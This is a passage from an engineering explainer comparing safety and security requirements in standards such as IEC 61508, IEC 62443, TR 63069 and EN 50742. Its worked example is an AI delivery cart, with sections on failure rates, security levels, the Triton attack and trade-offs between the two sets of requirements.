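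Rushby's taxonomy sorts system properties by interaction and coupling, two features that the sociologist Charles Perrow had used to explain industrial accidents, and leaves intent and direction aside. Its purpose is to find which properties engineers can build into the same system without conflict. Interaction is the extent to which one part of a system affects others. It is complex in an aircraft, where the fuel feeds the engines and also changes the balance of the plane. Coupling describes how much slack a system has, and a loosely coupled system leaves time to step in when something goes wrong. Safety benefits from few, simple interactions and loose coupling. Ordinary security does too, so Rushby groups the two and expects techniques to carry over from one to the other. Strict security, which also blocks indirect leaks such as the timed interruptions, goes in a different group because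 it requires fixed shares of the computer's resources, which remove the slack. In system design, two kinds of security can therefore differ more from each other than one of them differs from safety. Rushby admits that the classification is crude.

A practical way out is to ask two separate questions instead of looking for one line. Is the risk of harm higher than we tolerate? Did the system fail to withstand an intentional, unauthorised act? The first question concerns safety, the second concerns security, and their answers are independent. For the fog and the overtrusting driver, only the safety answer can be yes. Both answers are yes for the altered sign if such tampering is likely enough to make the risk intolerable, and for the poisoned data if the network now overlooks too many cyclists. For the stolen weights, only the security answer is yes. The power cut is a safety problem while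 the carts stand in traffic. If the storm had come at night, with every cart in the depot, both answers would be no, because the only consequence would have been late parcels.

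## Why do standards write two sets of requirements?

The IEC has separate standards for whether a system such as the delivery cart poses tolerable risks and whether it withstands attack, though a committee could put all the requirements in one list. Its general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, such as a circuit that brakes the cart when someone steps in front of it. The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems. The IEC developed it with the International Society of Automation, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of the field. Jens Braband, an engineer at Siemens, observed in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) that the two had "only been loosely linked".

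### Where IEC 61508 stops

The latest published edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's catalogue still listed it as in development afterwards (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates members to the British committee, lists early 2027 as the expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page.

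IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft sent to national committees, requires engineers to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" during hazard and risk analysis. Outside that phase, it sets no requirements for malevolent action, and it does not cover the precautions that stop unauthorised people from interfering with a safety system. For those precautions, it refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 series. It also refers them to a technical report, IEC TR 63069, for coordinating safety and security work. The cart's safety engineers would therefore have to record that somebody could disable the brakes over the radio link and work out what would follow, but they would use the security standards to find ways to prevent it.

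The abstract of the final text keeps most of this wording, including the exclusion, but changes "cybersecurity risk" to "security risk", which no longer suggests that the intruder must use a computer. It omits a sentence from the draft that called protective measures "essential" in all relevant phases of the life cycle once an assessment had found a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk. That sentence also appears in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

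Standards separated safety and security requirements before the third edition. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) cites two clauses of IEC 61508 that lead from hazard analysis to security requirements, and treats those requirements as additional to the ones in IEC 62443. According to IEC's catalogue, the machinery standard IEC 62061 also refers to another document for specific security measures instead of including them.

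The third edition takes a similarly cautious approach to AI. The 2025 draft sorts software related to AI into technology classes. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it covers the hardware that runs the software but not the software itself.

### Failure rates and adversaries

Safety engineers treat many hardware failures as random events with a rate. Suppose the cart has two detectors, a camera with its neural network and a laser scanner, and hits a pedestrian only when both miss her. Each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) If the misses are independent, both detectors fail together once in a million encounters:

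0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Real detectors share some causes of failure. Fog hampers both, and so does mud from the same puddle. Suppose that 5% of each detector's misses come from a shared cause that defeats both at once. Then the probability that both miss is:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

That is about 5 in 100,000, about fifty times worse than before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Engineers call these common cause failures. According to IEC, the third edition of part 2 of IEC 61508 introduces requirements on them.

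Now suppose that someone has found a way to blind both detectors, which works half the time, and that people use it in one encounter out of 10,000. The attacks add:

0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005

So the attacks double the risk, to about 1 in 10,000. If the engineers mount the detectors further apart and reduce the shared failures from 5% to 1%, the accidental risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. The risk from attacks stays the same, because the attackers picked a method that defeats both detectors.

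Engineers also can't assume that the attack rate they measure this year will hold next year. If someone posts the method online, attacks may become ten times as common within a week, and the total rises to about 55 in 100,000 although the cart hasn't changed. Braband (2017) argues in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* that past statistics are a poor guide for trains too, because one newly discovered vulnerability can change the threat at once and targeted attacks don't occur at random.

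CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) is a draft of the European standard EN 50742, released for comment, on protecting machinery against corruption of its software and data. It states that the probability of a malicious attempt "cannot be predicted", so designers must leave the likelihood of becoming a target out of the threat assessment. They may still use the attacker's capability, the time available and the machine's exposure to estimate how likely an attempt would be to succeed.

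Security specialists estimate the likelihood of attack in other settings. Braband cites NIST guidance that bases the estimate on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. He accepts such estimates for business risks, where a company looks for the best decision under uncertainty. In safety, a subjective probability is hard to defend because lives are at stake and an authority has to accept the assessment. The claim that attacks "cannot be predicted" is too strong in general, since banks forecast their losses from card fraud using records of many similar attempts. But the maker of a new delivery cart has no such record.

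Some safety failures are also unquantified. A systematic failure comes from the design, so it recurs whenever the same conditions do. For example, the network that missed the pedestrian in the dark coat would probably miss the same coat in the same light again. IEC concedes in the draft of IEC 61508 that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". Quantification alone therefore doesn't distinguish accidents from attacks. Engineers can at least estimate how often people wear dark coats at dusk, whereas an attacker who learns about the weakness will create the conditions on purpose.

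### Hazard coverage and threat coverage

These differences affect what counts as proof. Suppose the cart's engineers want to show that a detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000. If it misses nobody in 3,000 test encounters that represent its normal use, they can claim this with about 95% confidence, because a detector with that miss rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

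Security has no equivalent calculation. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a system, and a successful attempt proves that a vulnerability exists. If they fail after three weeks, the owner learns only that those people could not break in during that time. Someone with three months or a new technique might succeed, and even 3,000 failed attempts by the same team would not establish how often other attackers would succeed.

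Both kinds of evidence also depend on lists. The safety engineer must show that every hazard on one list has a measure that reduces its risk enough, and the security engineer must show that every threat on another list has a countermeasure. In the draft of EN 50742, the designer identifies all potential hazards first and then assesses threats. CENELEC's reason is that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards", though exploiting a vulnerability can defeat the protective measures against an existing hazard.

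That claim fits the ISO/IEC definition of a hazard, and it explains why threat lists are harder to complete. A cart has few sources of harm, and most of them are visible on a drawing. A threat list has to cover the ways someone could turn those sources against people, which include every interface and every technique that someone may yet invent.

### Freezing a design and patching it

Safety evidence applies to the system the engineers tested, so they have good reason not to change it. IEC 61508 has a clause on modification and retrofit, and engineers who make a change that affects a safety function must go back through earlier steps of the work. On a railway, the approved design may stay in service for decades. Braband reports that contracts usually require support for over 25 years, and that many mechanical and relay signalling systems last much longer.

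Security has to be reassessed more often than safety. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* recommends periodic security assessments, with each new vulnerability translated into a new security requirement. An annex to a technical specification on machinery security, listed in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, covers events that should trigger a new security risk assessment. A table in *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by the consultancy IBF Solutions, describes classic machine safety as "mostly static over the service life" and protection against corruption as "highly dynamic".

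The two pressures conflict when someone publishes a flaw in the software that also runs the cart's brakes. The brakes remain open to attack until the engineers install a patch, but an untested patch may itself impair them. Machine learning makes this worse, because retraining the network so that tape no longer fools it changes the learned weights, and the network may then recognise pedestrians less well. Separate requirements help only if the engineers also separate the parts, so that they can patch the radio software without changing the braking software.

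The draft of EN 50742 treats every change to safety-related software as an "intervention", whether a technician installed an update or an intruder altered the code. The machine must record each intervention automatically, and the records must last at least five years. An investigator can then find out which software was running when someone was hurt, and whether it was the version the safety engineers had tested.

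### Different people, different duties

Safety and security work also falls to different people. IBF Solutions describes machine builders in which the design department handles safety and the IT or automation department handles security, and urges the two to work together from the early design phase. The division extends beyond the factory. IEC 62443 has parts for the operator, who runs a security programme and installs patches, the integrator, who assembles the system, and the component suppliers. A supplier can make a secure radio module without ever seeing the cart, but the cart's safety depends on the whole vehicle and the streets it uses.

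Someone must also check the work, so the draft of IEC 61508 adds an annex setting minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess functional safety. In Braband's railway scheme, the operator and the safety authority decide together which attackers the system must withstand, because the supplier cannot decide how much protection the public should have.

This is the weakest of the reasons. Companies can reorganise departments and committees can merge, so the existing division of labour may be as much a result of the separate standards as a cause of them. The difference in skills would remain after a merger, because few people can both calculate the failure rate of a brake circuit and break into a radio protocol.

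### Integrity levels and security levels

Both standards grade their requirements in numbered levels, which makes them easy to equate. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that each safety requirement in IEC 61508 has one part that states what the system must do, such as "brake when an object is closer than two metres", and another that states how dependably the system must do it, as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

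For a rarely needed function, SIL 1 allows a dangerous failure in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Under the standard, 1 in 100,000 is also the lowest rate that can be claimed for a single system. For functions that work continuously, the lowest rate is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

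Nobody can test software for that long. Ladkin (2019) explains in a mailing-list post, *IEC TR 63069*, that for design faults the standard requires only a "systematic capability" matching the SIL, which developers show by following methods from long tables. The SIL of a piece of software therefore describes how rigorously people developed it. The third edition clarifies the difference between the level a function requires and the capability its developers achieve.

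Security levels in IEC 62443 describe attackers. An engineer divides the system into zones and conduits and gives each one a level. The same security requirements apply throughout a zone, and conduits are the channels that connect zones.

| | Safety integrity level | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to | a safety function, such as emergency braking | a zone or conduit, such as the radio link |
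| Measures | how rarely the function may fail dangerously; for software, the rigour of development | what kind of attacker the protection must withstand |
| Level 1 | dangerous failure in at most 1 in 10 demands | casual or unintended violation |
| Level 2 | at most 1 in 100 | simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation |
| Level 3 | at most 1 in 1,000 | sophisticated means, moderate resources, system-specific skills, moderate motivation |
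| Level 4 | at most 1 in 10,000 | sophisticated means, extended resources, system-specific skills, high motivation |

Converting between the columns would require knowing how often each type of attacker strikes and how often they succeed, and nobody has a stable figure for either. The security level also depends on how exposed the system is. A brake circuit may need SIL 3 because its failure would kill someone, but need hardly any protection against hackers because it has no outside connection. A customer parcel-tracking display may need no SIL, even though anyone on the internet can attack it.

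IEC 62443 groups its security requirements under seven headings: identification and authentication, control of use, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability of resources. Each heading can have its own level from 0 to 4, so a security level is a set of seven numbers with 5⁷ = 78,125 possible combinations.

Braband describes an early draft of one part of IEC 62443 that derived the security level from a risk score. Assessors rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied them. They divided the product by 4, which the draft took as the tolerable risk without giving a reason, then subtracted 0.25 and rounded down, up to a maximum of level 4. A score of 8 gave level 1 and a score of 9 gave level 2. The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again.

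Braband's main objections are that the formula fitted badly with the rest of the series, which defines levels by attacker, and that it multiplied ratings that only express an order. A rating of 4 means more likely than a 3, but not necessarily twice as likely as a 2. The choice of numbers can therefore reverse the result. An event that is certain to happen but has trivial impact scores 5 × 1 = 5, less than an unlikely event with moderate impact, which scores 2 × 3 = 6. If the same five steps are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the scores become 16 and 8, and the first event looks worse.

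A German guideline for railway signalling, which Braband also describes, avoids the problem by starting from the attacker. Assessors score the attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4. An attacker with medium resources and only common know-how gets a preliminary level of 3, because money can buy missing skills. The assessors subtract one level, and never more, if the attacker has to come to the site, would be traceable, or could do little harm to safety. A level of 2 then applies to five of the seven headings, while confidentiality and availability stay at 1 because they matter little to railway safety. Availability presumably matters little because trains stop when the signalling fails.

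The draft of EN 50742 comes closest to linking the two scales. It gives each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3. Level 0 is for completely isolated systems, and level 3 is for those where a successful attack is highly likely, for example because they are connected to the internet. The level also depends on the severity of the injury, so a moderate potential for attack normally calls for level 2, but level 1 may be enough if the harm is reversible. At level 1, a checksum can show that the software is intact when the machine starts, whereas level 3 requires cryptographic checks because attackers can forge a checksum. The safety analysis therefore helps determine the security measures, but the SRSL doesn't convert either scale into the other.

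### The case for a single process

Laprie's concept of dependability, which covers both safety and security, suggests that one team could instead make a single list of everything that could go wrong and judge the total risk. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) proposes an integrated method of this kind for designing systems that are both dependable and secure. The method builds on layer of protection analysis, which chemical plants use to check whether their successive safeguards reduce a risk enough.

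The best argument for this is that two risks can each be acceptable when their total is not. In the example with the two detectors, accidents and attacks each contributed about 5 double misses in 100,000 encounters. Suppose society tolerates 8. The safety team and the security team each find 5 and approve the cart, but pedestrians face all 10, and it makes no difference to them whether an accident or an attack causes an injury.

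The two sets of requirements also overlap. Braband compared the 41 requirements at security level 1 with what railway safety standards already require. The safety standards directly covered more than half, and good practice in railway safety usually met another quarter. The remaining quarter, mostly about availability and tracing who did what, fell outside normal safety work. He proposes writing all 41 into the specification of every safety-related signalling system, so that nobody needs a separate security certificate at that level.

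Some side effects of protective measures are visible only when safety and security are examined together. In *Converging Safety and Security*, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026) built a chain of factory equipment from a wireless sensor to a controller, then added safety and security protections one after the other. Cryptography on the sensor's radio link increased the average delay only from 1.50 to 1.86 milliseconds. But the protected messages were longer, so fewer devices fitted on each radio track: eight without any protection, four with the safety checks, and two with a four-byte authentication code as well. A security engineer who looked only at the delay would have missed this loss of capacity, and a safety engineer might have planned for four sensors per track when only two would fit.

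Defenders of separate requirements can accept all of this and still object to a single process. Adding 5 and 5 makes sense only if both figures are reliable, and the second depends on an attack rate that may be wrong by a factor of ten next month, so adding them would treat a guess as a measurement. A process organised around injury would also have no obvious way to handle the stolen weights. If one certificate covered everything, each security patch could reopen the whole safety approval.

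Conflicts between safety and security measures don't require merging the two sets of requirements either. The draft of EN 50742 requires that security countermeasures not impair functional safety, and gives the example of checking that cryptography doesn't slow a safety function too much.

The reply justifies keeping the requirements separate, but not assessing the risks separately. An uncertain attack rate is a reason to leave a margin, and the safety team cannot leave one for a risk it considers someone else's responsibility. Braband's own scheme comes close to combining the two assessments. He wants to keep safety and security requirements and their certification apart "as far as possible", but includes the security requirements that affect safety in the safety case. Engineers first set the security level according to the type of attacker, then check it against the threat scenarios. If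 a scenario still looks too risky, either they chose the wrong level or the scenario concerns something other than safety, such as loss of reputation after a data breach, and needs a separate security requirement.

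## How does a safety requirement depend on security?

Safety engineers analyse a system with specific hardware, a specific software version and assumptions about the signals that reach it. Suppose the delivery cart has a guard that must brake when an object comes within two metres, and tests show that it fails in 5 of every 10,000 encounters. If an intruder installs a version of the software that never brakes, that failure rate is still accurate for the tested version but no longer applies to the cart.

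A few altered carts can spoil the result for a whole fleet. If p is the share of carts that intruders have altered, and an altered guard always fails, the average failure rate is:

(1 − p) × 0.0005 + p × 1

With one cart in 1,000 altered, this comes to about 0.0015, three times the tested figure, which moves the fleet's average from the SIL 3 range into the SIL 2 range. Nobody can measure p in advance, because attacks don't happen at a steady rate. But anyone who claims 5 failures in 10,000 for carts in service is also claiming, usually without realising it, that intruders have altered far fewer than 5 carts in 10,000. A stricter safety target therefore requires stronger security.

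Without changing the software, an attacker can also send the guard false distances or overload the controller so that it reacts too late. BSI gives a similar example in its guidance on machinery security, in which an attack on a machine's availability can lead someone to bypass a safety function.

### The security environment

The IEC's main guidance on how safety depends on security is *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), better known as TR 63069. It explains how to apply IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, together with the IEC 62443 security series. The committee first asked whether to manage safety and security in cooperation, as one integrated system, or separately, and its answer depends on three terms.

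- The *safety domain* is the safety work that assigned people or organisations do under IEC 61508, together with its results.
- The *security domain* is the equivalent work under IEC 62443.
- The *security environment* is an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective".

Safety and security are two kinds of work that can apply to the same part of a machine. Safety engineers calculate how often the cart's brake controller fails, and security engineers work out who could tamper with it.

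The definition of the security environment is harder to apply. Ladkin quotes a longer description from the text as it stood shortly before publication. It describes the environment as a set of countermeasures at its perimeter, between the functional units inside it, and at the units themselves. For the cart, these might be a firewall on the radio link, authentication of the messages from the camera to the brakes, and a brake controller that runs only software with a valid digital signature. The countermeasures can form layers, so an attacker who gets through the firewall still has to defeat the signature check.

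Ladkin reduces the procedure to four steps, some of which the text leaves implicit:

1. Security specialists assess the threats, write security requirements and choose countermeasures to meet them.
2. Those countermeasures make up the security environment.
3. Safety engineers assess the hazards on the assumption that security is assured.
4. Development continues as usual from the results of the safety assessment.

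Suppliers can then rely on the same assumption. The OPC Foundation, which publishes industrial communication standards, has a specification for safety messages that sets no security requirements. It states that an appropriate security environment is necessary and requires a threat and risk analysis of the final application. A supplier can therefore show that its component complies without testing security, and whoever assembles the cart must ensure that the assumption holds.

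### The same assumption for AI

DIN and DKE, Germany's general and electrotechnical standards bodies, apply this principle to AI in the second edition of their *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They report a consensus that security is a basic prerequisite for safe operation. They add that safety engineers have to assume that security measures work, and that the engineers' assessment "can only be valid if this prerequisite is assumed". They base this on TR 63069 and on the work of the team revising IEC 61508.

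The engineers have shown that the failure rate is 5 in 10,000 if the cart runs the tested version of the software. Their reasoning about the guard can be sound even if someone hacks the cart. But the public needs that failure rate to hold for the software the cart is actually running, and that depends on security.

For a trained network, the assumption also has to cover events before the tests, such as data poisoning, which DIN and DKE list among the additional risks of AI. If someone poisons the cart's training pictures so that the network ignores cyclists with a certain sticker on their helmets, the cart on the street may run exactly the software that the engineers tested, but the tests would miss the fault unless a test cyclist happened to wear the sticker. A signature check would not help, because it only protects against later changes to the network.

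### Who checks the assumption?

Ladkin (2018), in *"Protected" Environments*, gives the example of a control computer in one building and a turbine in another, connected by cables that pass through repeaters, which boost the signal. Engineers who follow the guidance and assume that the cables are secure will add a checksum against noise but see no need to encrypt the messages. An employee with access to a repeater can then intercept the messages and send altered ones.

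Ladkin's main objection is that nobody has to check whether the security assessment is complete. He prefers the approach of ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, which describes a security environment by listing the assets, the threats and the people who might carry them out. The list shows which attacks the measures should withstand, and makes clear that protection against any other attack isn't guaranteed. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, calls the notion of a security environment "overly-strong", and Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, calls the whole document a misleading guide to the cybersecurity of such systems.

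The division of labour in IEC TR 63069 is reasonable if the safety engineers receive a list of what the countermeasures cover, with evidence, and learn when an item on it stops being true. The statement "Security is assured" provides neither the list nor the updates. Every engineer relies on other people's work, and a bridge designer assumes that the steel has its stated strength. But the designer receives a test certificate for the steel, and a newly published technique doesn't weaken it, as a new attack technique can weaken a security countermeasure.

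### Triton

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that is separate from the ordinary controls and shuts the process down if, say, the pressure gets too high. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the controllers of such a system. The software could change how the controllers worked. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and an investigation uncovered the intrusion.

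*If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019), a paper for chemical engineers, uses the first reported cyber-attack on a safety system to show that such systems need security measures, because without them an attack can invalidate the systems' safety arguments. It adds that the risk comes from networked digital technology in general, which existing safety analysis cannot deal with adequately.

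If dangerous pressure and a failed safety system were independent, they would rarely occur together, just as the cart's two detectors would rarely miss at the same time. But an intruder who has taken over both sets of controllers can disable the safety system and then raise the pressure. The Saudi plant shut down safely, but that gives little reassurance about an intruder who avoids triggering the fault.

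### From guidance to a specification

IEC is turning TR 63069, a technical report that offers only guidance, into a technical specification. According to DIN's project notice, *Framework for safety and security*, the German project began on 25 April 2025 and the new document will specify requirements and recommendations. The specification will also absorb IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), a provisional document on coordinating safety and security work. IEC withdrew that document in January 2025. CENELEC and IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020) is a European edition of the technical report, and its catalogue entry describes the framework as relevant well beyond traditional manufacturing.

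PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a training module by the control engineer Ian Gibson, sets out the process in a committee draft of the specification:

identify the system → analyse hazards → assign safety functions → make a first security assessment → divide the system into zones → write first safety requirements → assess security in detail → combine the requirements

Hazard analysis now comes before the security assessment, reversing the order in Ladkin's four steps. This is an improvement because security specialists cannot judge how serious a break-in would be until they know how the equipment can hurt people. For the cart, the safety team would tell the security team that a brake failure could kill a pedestrian and identify the controllers that prevent it. The security team would return a diagram of the zones and the data that flows between them. The safety team could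 then write its first requirements knowing, for example, that the brakes share a zone with the camera but not with the radio.

If the initial risk is higher than tolerable, the security team examines particular attacks in detail, using the hazards and existing safety functions as inputs. The engineers then combine the safety and security requirements and check the remaining risk. If it is still too high, they repeat the process. If they find no solution within the existing policies, they reconsider the project's basic inputs. For example, the cart's owner might give up remote steering.

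The draft places the first pass late in preliminary engineering, before anyone fixes the cost and schedule. This pass involves control, safety and security engineers and the people who will operate the system. PERA describes the draft's contents as purely informative and open to revision, so the sequence may change.

### Security-informed safety

In 2013, Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud proposed "security-informed safety", with the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe". According to Zhao, they started from an existing structured safety argument and examined how security affects it. An engineer using this approach asks how an attacker could make each claim in a safety case false.

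Zhao illustrates this dependence with a self-driving vehicle whose safety case claims that every identified hazard has a countermeasure. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes the thresholds for detecting objects. The list of hazards may still be complete and every countermeasure may still be in the design, but the claim no longer holds for that vehicle. The missing evidence concerns the signature check, the software suppliers and the threats that the designers considered, but a reviewer who thinks only about hazards would ask for a longer list of hazards instead.

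The slogan makes security a necessary condition for safety, but it can easily be misread as saying that the two are the same. A cart that nobody can hack may still fail to detect the pedestrian in the dark coat. Zhao applies the distinction to arguments, saying that a security problem can defeat a safety case without becoming a safety problem.

The slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe" is too broad, even if it only means that security is necessary for safety. NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, publishes a code of practice on security-informed safety for railways. The code covers threats that could pose unacceptable risks to rail users and wider society, but leaves out privacy, confidentiality and theft where they don't directly affect safety. A railway that leaks its passengers' addresses isn't secure, but its trains may still be safe. It would be more accurate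 to say that a system isn't safe if an attack on it is likely enough to cause serious harm.

### The Safety-Security Assurance Framework

If attacks can defeat safety arguments, that seems to be a reason to analyze safety and security together. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) examined several methods that merge the two analyses and found that they work less well over a system's whole life than at its start.

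- STPA-Sec adds security to an established safety method that studies how a system's controls can go wrong. In a car industry case study, it was most useful at the concept stage but couldn't meet all the needs of joint assurance on its own.
- SAHARA brings both professions together to brainstorm, using a list of prompts. It takes a lot of time and assumes that everybody in the room is competent enough to contribute.
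- Combined fault and attack trees show how random failures and deliberate acts can lead to the same accident. They have trouble representing events that depend on one another, so analysts may misidentify a path of attack.

Johnson and Kelly point out that several major security patches may arrive in the time it takes to repeat such an analysis. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so they can't attend every meeting that a joint method requires. A single score for both risks would hide how uncertain the security part is.

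Their alternative, the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), lets each team keep its own methods and experts. The teams exchange information about risk at agreed "synchronisation points", an arrangement that Johnson and Kelly call independent co-assurance. To give the teams a common structure, they adapted a set of principles for software safety to security:

1. Define software security requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's vulnerabilities.
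2. Preserve the intent of those requirements when dividing them into more detailed ones.
3. Satisfy the requirements.
4. Identify and mitigate vulnerabilities that the software's own behaviour introduces.
5. Match the confidence in all this to how much the software contributes to the system's risk.

Johnson and Kelly number the last principle "4+1" because it governs how thoroughly engineers must apply the other four. They say that safety and security arguments are easier to connect when they share a structure, though they acknowledge that the result looks like an exercise in renaming. Suppose the cart's security team finds that an intruder could install unsigned software through the maintenance port. At the next synchronisation point, it tells the safety team, whose case depends on the brakes running the tested version. The safety team can see that this claim is now in doubt without knowing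 how the attack works, and it can cap the fleet's speed until the security team closes the port.

The framework's weak point is the delay between meetings. If the teams meet every three months and somebody publishes the flaw the day after a meeting, the safety case could be wrong until the next one, so some discoveries would have to prompt the teams to exchange information immediately. The 2019 paper also proposed the framework without testing it. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) applied it to a case study. It took its requirements from IEC 61508 and the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and linked them with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how the probability of one claim depends on others.

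### When the requirements conflict

Protection against attackers can also make a system more dangerous. PERA's module defines a conflict between safety and security as one where a system can't achieve its target performance because safety measures and security countermeasures "are not coordinated". This definition fits many conflicts, but some remain even after the measures have been coordinated.

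Safety and security conflict at the doors of the depot where the carts charge overnight. The doors should open because the batteries can catch fire, but they should stay locked because the parcels are worth stealing. Most of the conflict disappears once the engineers specify who needs to get through, and in which direction. A push bar on the inside lets people leave without a key, and a lock on the outside keeps strangers out. An electric lock is harder to get right. If it opens when the power fails, a burglar can cut the power to get in, and if it stays shut, a fire that cuts the power can trap people. A mechanical push bar lets people out in either case.

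Passwords cause a similar problem for emergency stops. A cart travelling at 15 km/h covers about 40 metres in the ten seconds someone might need to type one. The stop button should therefore work for anybody, and the engineers can require a password to restart the cart, because a delay then only wastes time. Pranksters will sometimes stop a cart, but the operator can probably tolerate that. A stop command sent by radio is different, because the control centre's computer can authenticate it without anyone typing.

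An attacker can exploit a safe shutdown. If the carts stop whenever they lose radio contact, a saboteur with a jammer can block a street at rush hour. Frequent false stops may also tempt staff to disable the function. The engineers could program a cart that loses contact to pull over slowly to the kerb, using its own sensors, before it stops. But they can't let it ignore people in its path, so a thief will always be able to stop it by standing in front of it. The sensible response is to accept this and protect the contents with a better lock on the lid.

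Software updates are the hardest case, because clearer requirements don't remove the conflict between freezing a tested design and patching it. Under PERA's rule, security improvements must not make safety worse. But that rule isn't enough to decide whether to patch a flaw in the braking software, because an untested patch and an unpatched flaw both endanger pedestrians. The operator has to compare the two risks and consider other options, such as switching off the radio, lowering the speed limit or keeping the carts in the depot while the engineers repeat the braking tests.

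### Deciding and recording a trade-off

Ladkin argues that standards must include a step in which engineers compare the two sets of requirements and resolve contradictions. His example is an airport terminal with vending machines. To maximize the machines' availability, the terminal must be open day and night, but security may require it to open only when guards are on duty. If the availability engineers and the security engineers work separately, each group can meet its own goals on paper without anyone noticing that the goals conflict. TR 63069 has a clause on trade-off analysis, and the draft specification adds the step in which engineers combine the requirements.

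The safety and security teams should decide together. Johnson and Kelly doubt that a specialist in one field would have the oversight and authority to judge effects in the other, and warn that people who know little about security can become overconfident in a safety argument. They also describe the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, an established way for software architects to compare designs by examining how well each meets its quality goals and how those goals affect one another. It typically takes four days, which is reasonable for choosing the cart's architecture but slow for an urgent patch.

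Johnson and Kelly observe that safety is often non-negotiable, while security is more often a matter of spending in proportion to the threat. Engineers can therefore trade a password's length against its convenience, but they can't exceed the tolerable level of risk to pedestrians in order to protect the parcels better. They must still judge how much protection is enough. A code of practice from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, says that "reasonably practicable" risk reduction, a common test in British safety law, is hard to define for cybersecurity.

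A useful record of the braking patch would describe the flaw and the hazard it exposes, the options the engineers considered, the tests they repeated and the risk that remains. It would also identify the person who accepted that risk and the event that would reopen the decision, such as a published attack on the new version. The record belongs in the safety case because the patch changed the software that the safety case describes. But Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument can show attackers the system's weaknesses. The engineers can keep the details of the attack in a restricted security file and refer to it from the safety case, as long as the independent safety assessor can read both.

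## How would the two sets be written for one AI system?

Car engineers would draw on four standards to write the delivery cart's requirements. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers harm that a system causes when nothing has failed, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. Suppose the cart is a series-production road vehicle, so that all four apply. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera's images, a controller brakes for them, and the maker sends software updates wirelessly. The figures below are illustrative.

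### Conditions and speed

Engineers first write down the conditions in which the cart must brake reliably. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, a simulator-only emergency braking system that uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians. The conditions were limited to rural roads in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the process they followed required 34 items of evidence.

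The cart can't be so selective. It drives on residential streets, by day or under street lamps, among any number of adults and children, though not in snow or dense fog. Its top speed is 15 km/h, or 4.17 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then loses 3 metres per second of speed every second, its stopping distance is:

4.17 × 0.5 + 4.17² / (2 × 3) ≈ 2.1 + 2.9 = 5.0 metres

At 8 km/h the same calculation gives about 2 metres. A child may step out from between parked cars three metres ahead, so the operating conditions also limit the cart to 8 km/h beside parked cars.

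### Rating the hazard

Hazard analysis under ISO 26262 starts from the ways a function can go wrong. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), a study of driverless vehicles in a depot, examines each function with four guide words: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For the cart's braking, these correspond to four possible hazards: not braking for a pedestrian, braking when nobody is there, braking too weakly, and braking but then releasing the brakes. Borg and colleagues identified the first two hazards for SMIRK and called the second "ghost braking".

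*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a hazardous event combines a hazard with a situation. Here, the cart is travelling at 15 km/h and fails to brake when somebody crosses in front of it. The team rates this event on three scales.

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). The depot study treats impacts below 10 miles per hour, about 16 km/h, as low. But an elderly person could break a hip in the fall, so the team chooses S2.
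- Exposure runs from E0 ("almost never") to E4 ("very frequently"). People cross in front of the cart on every trip, which makes it E4.
- Controllability measures whether an average driver could avoid the harm, and C3 is the worst rating. The cart has no driver, so the team chooses C3.

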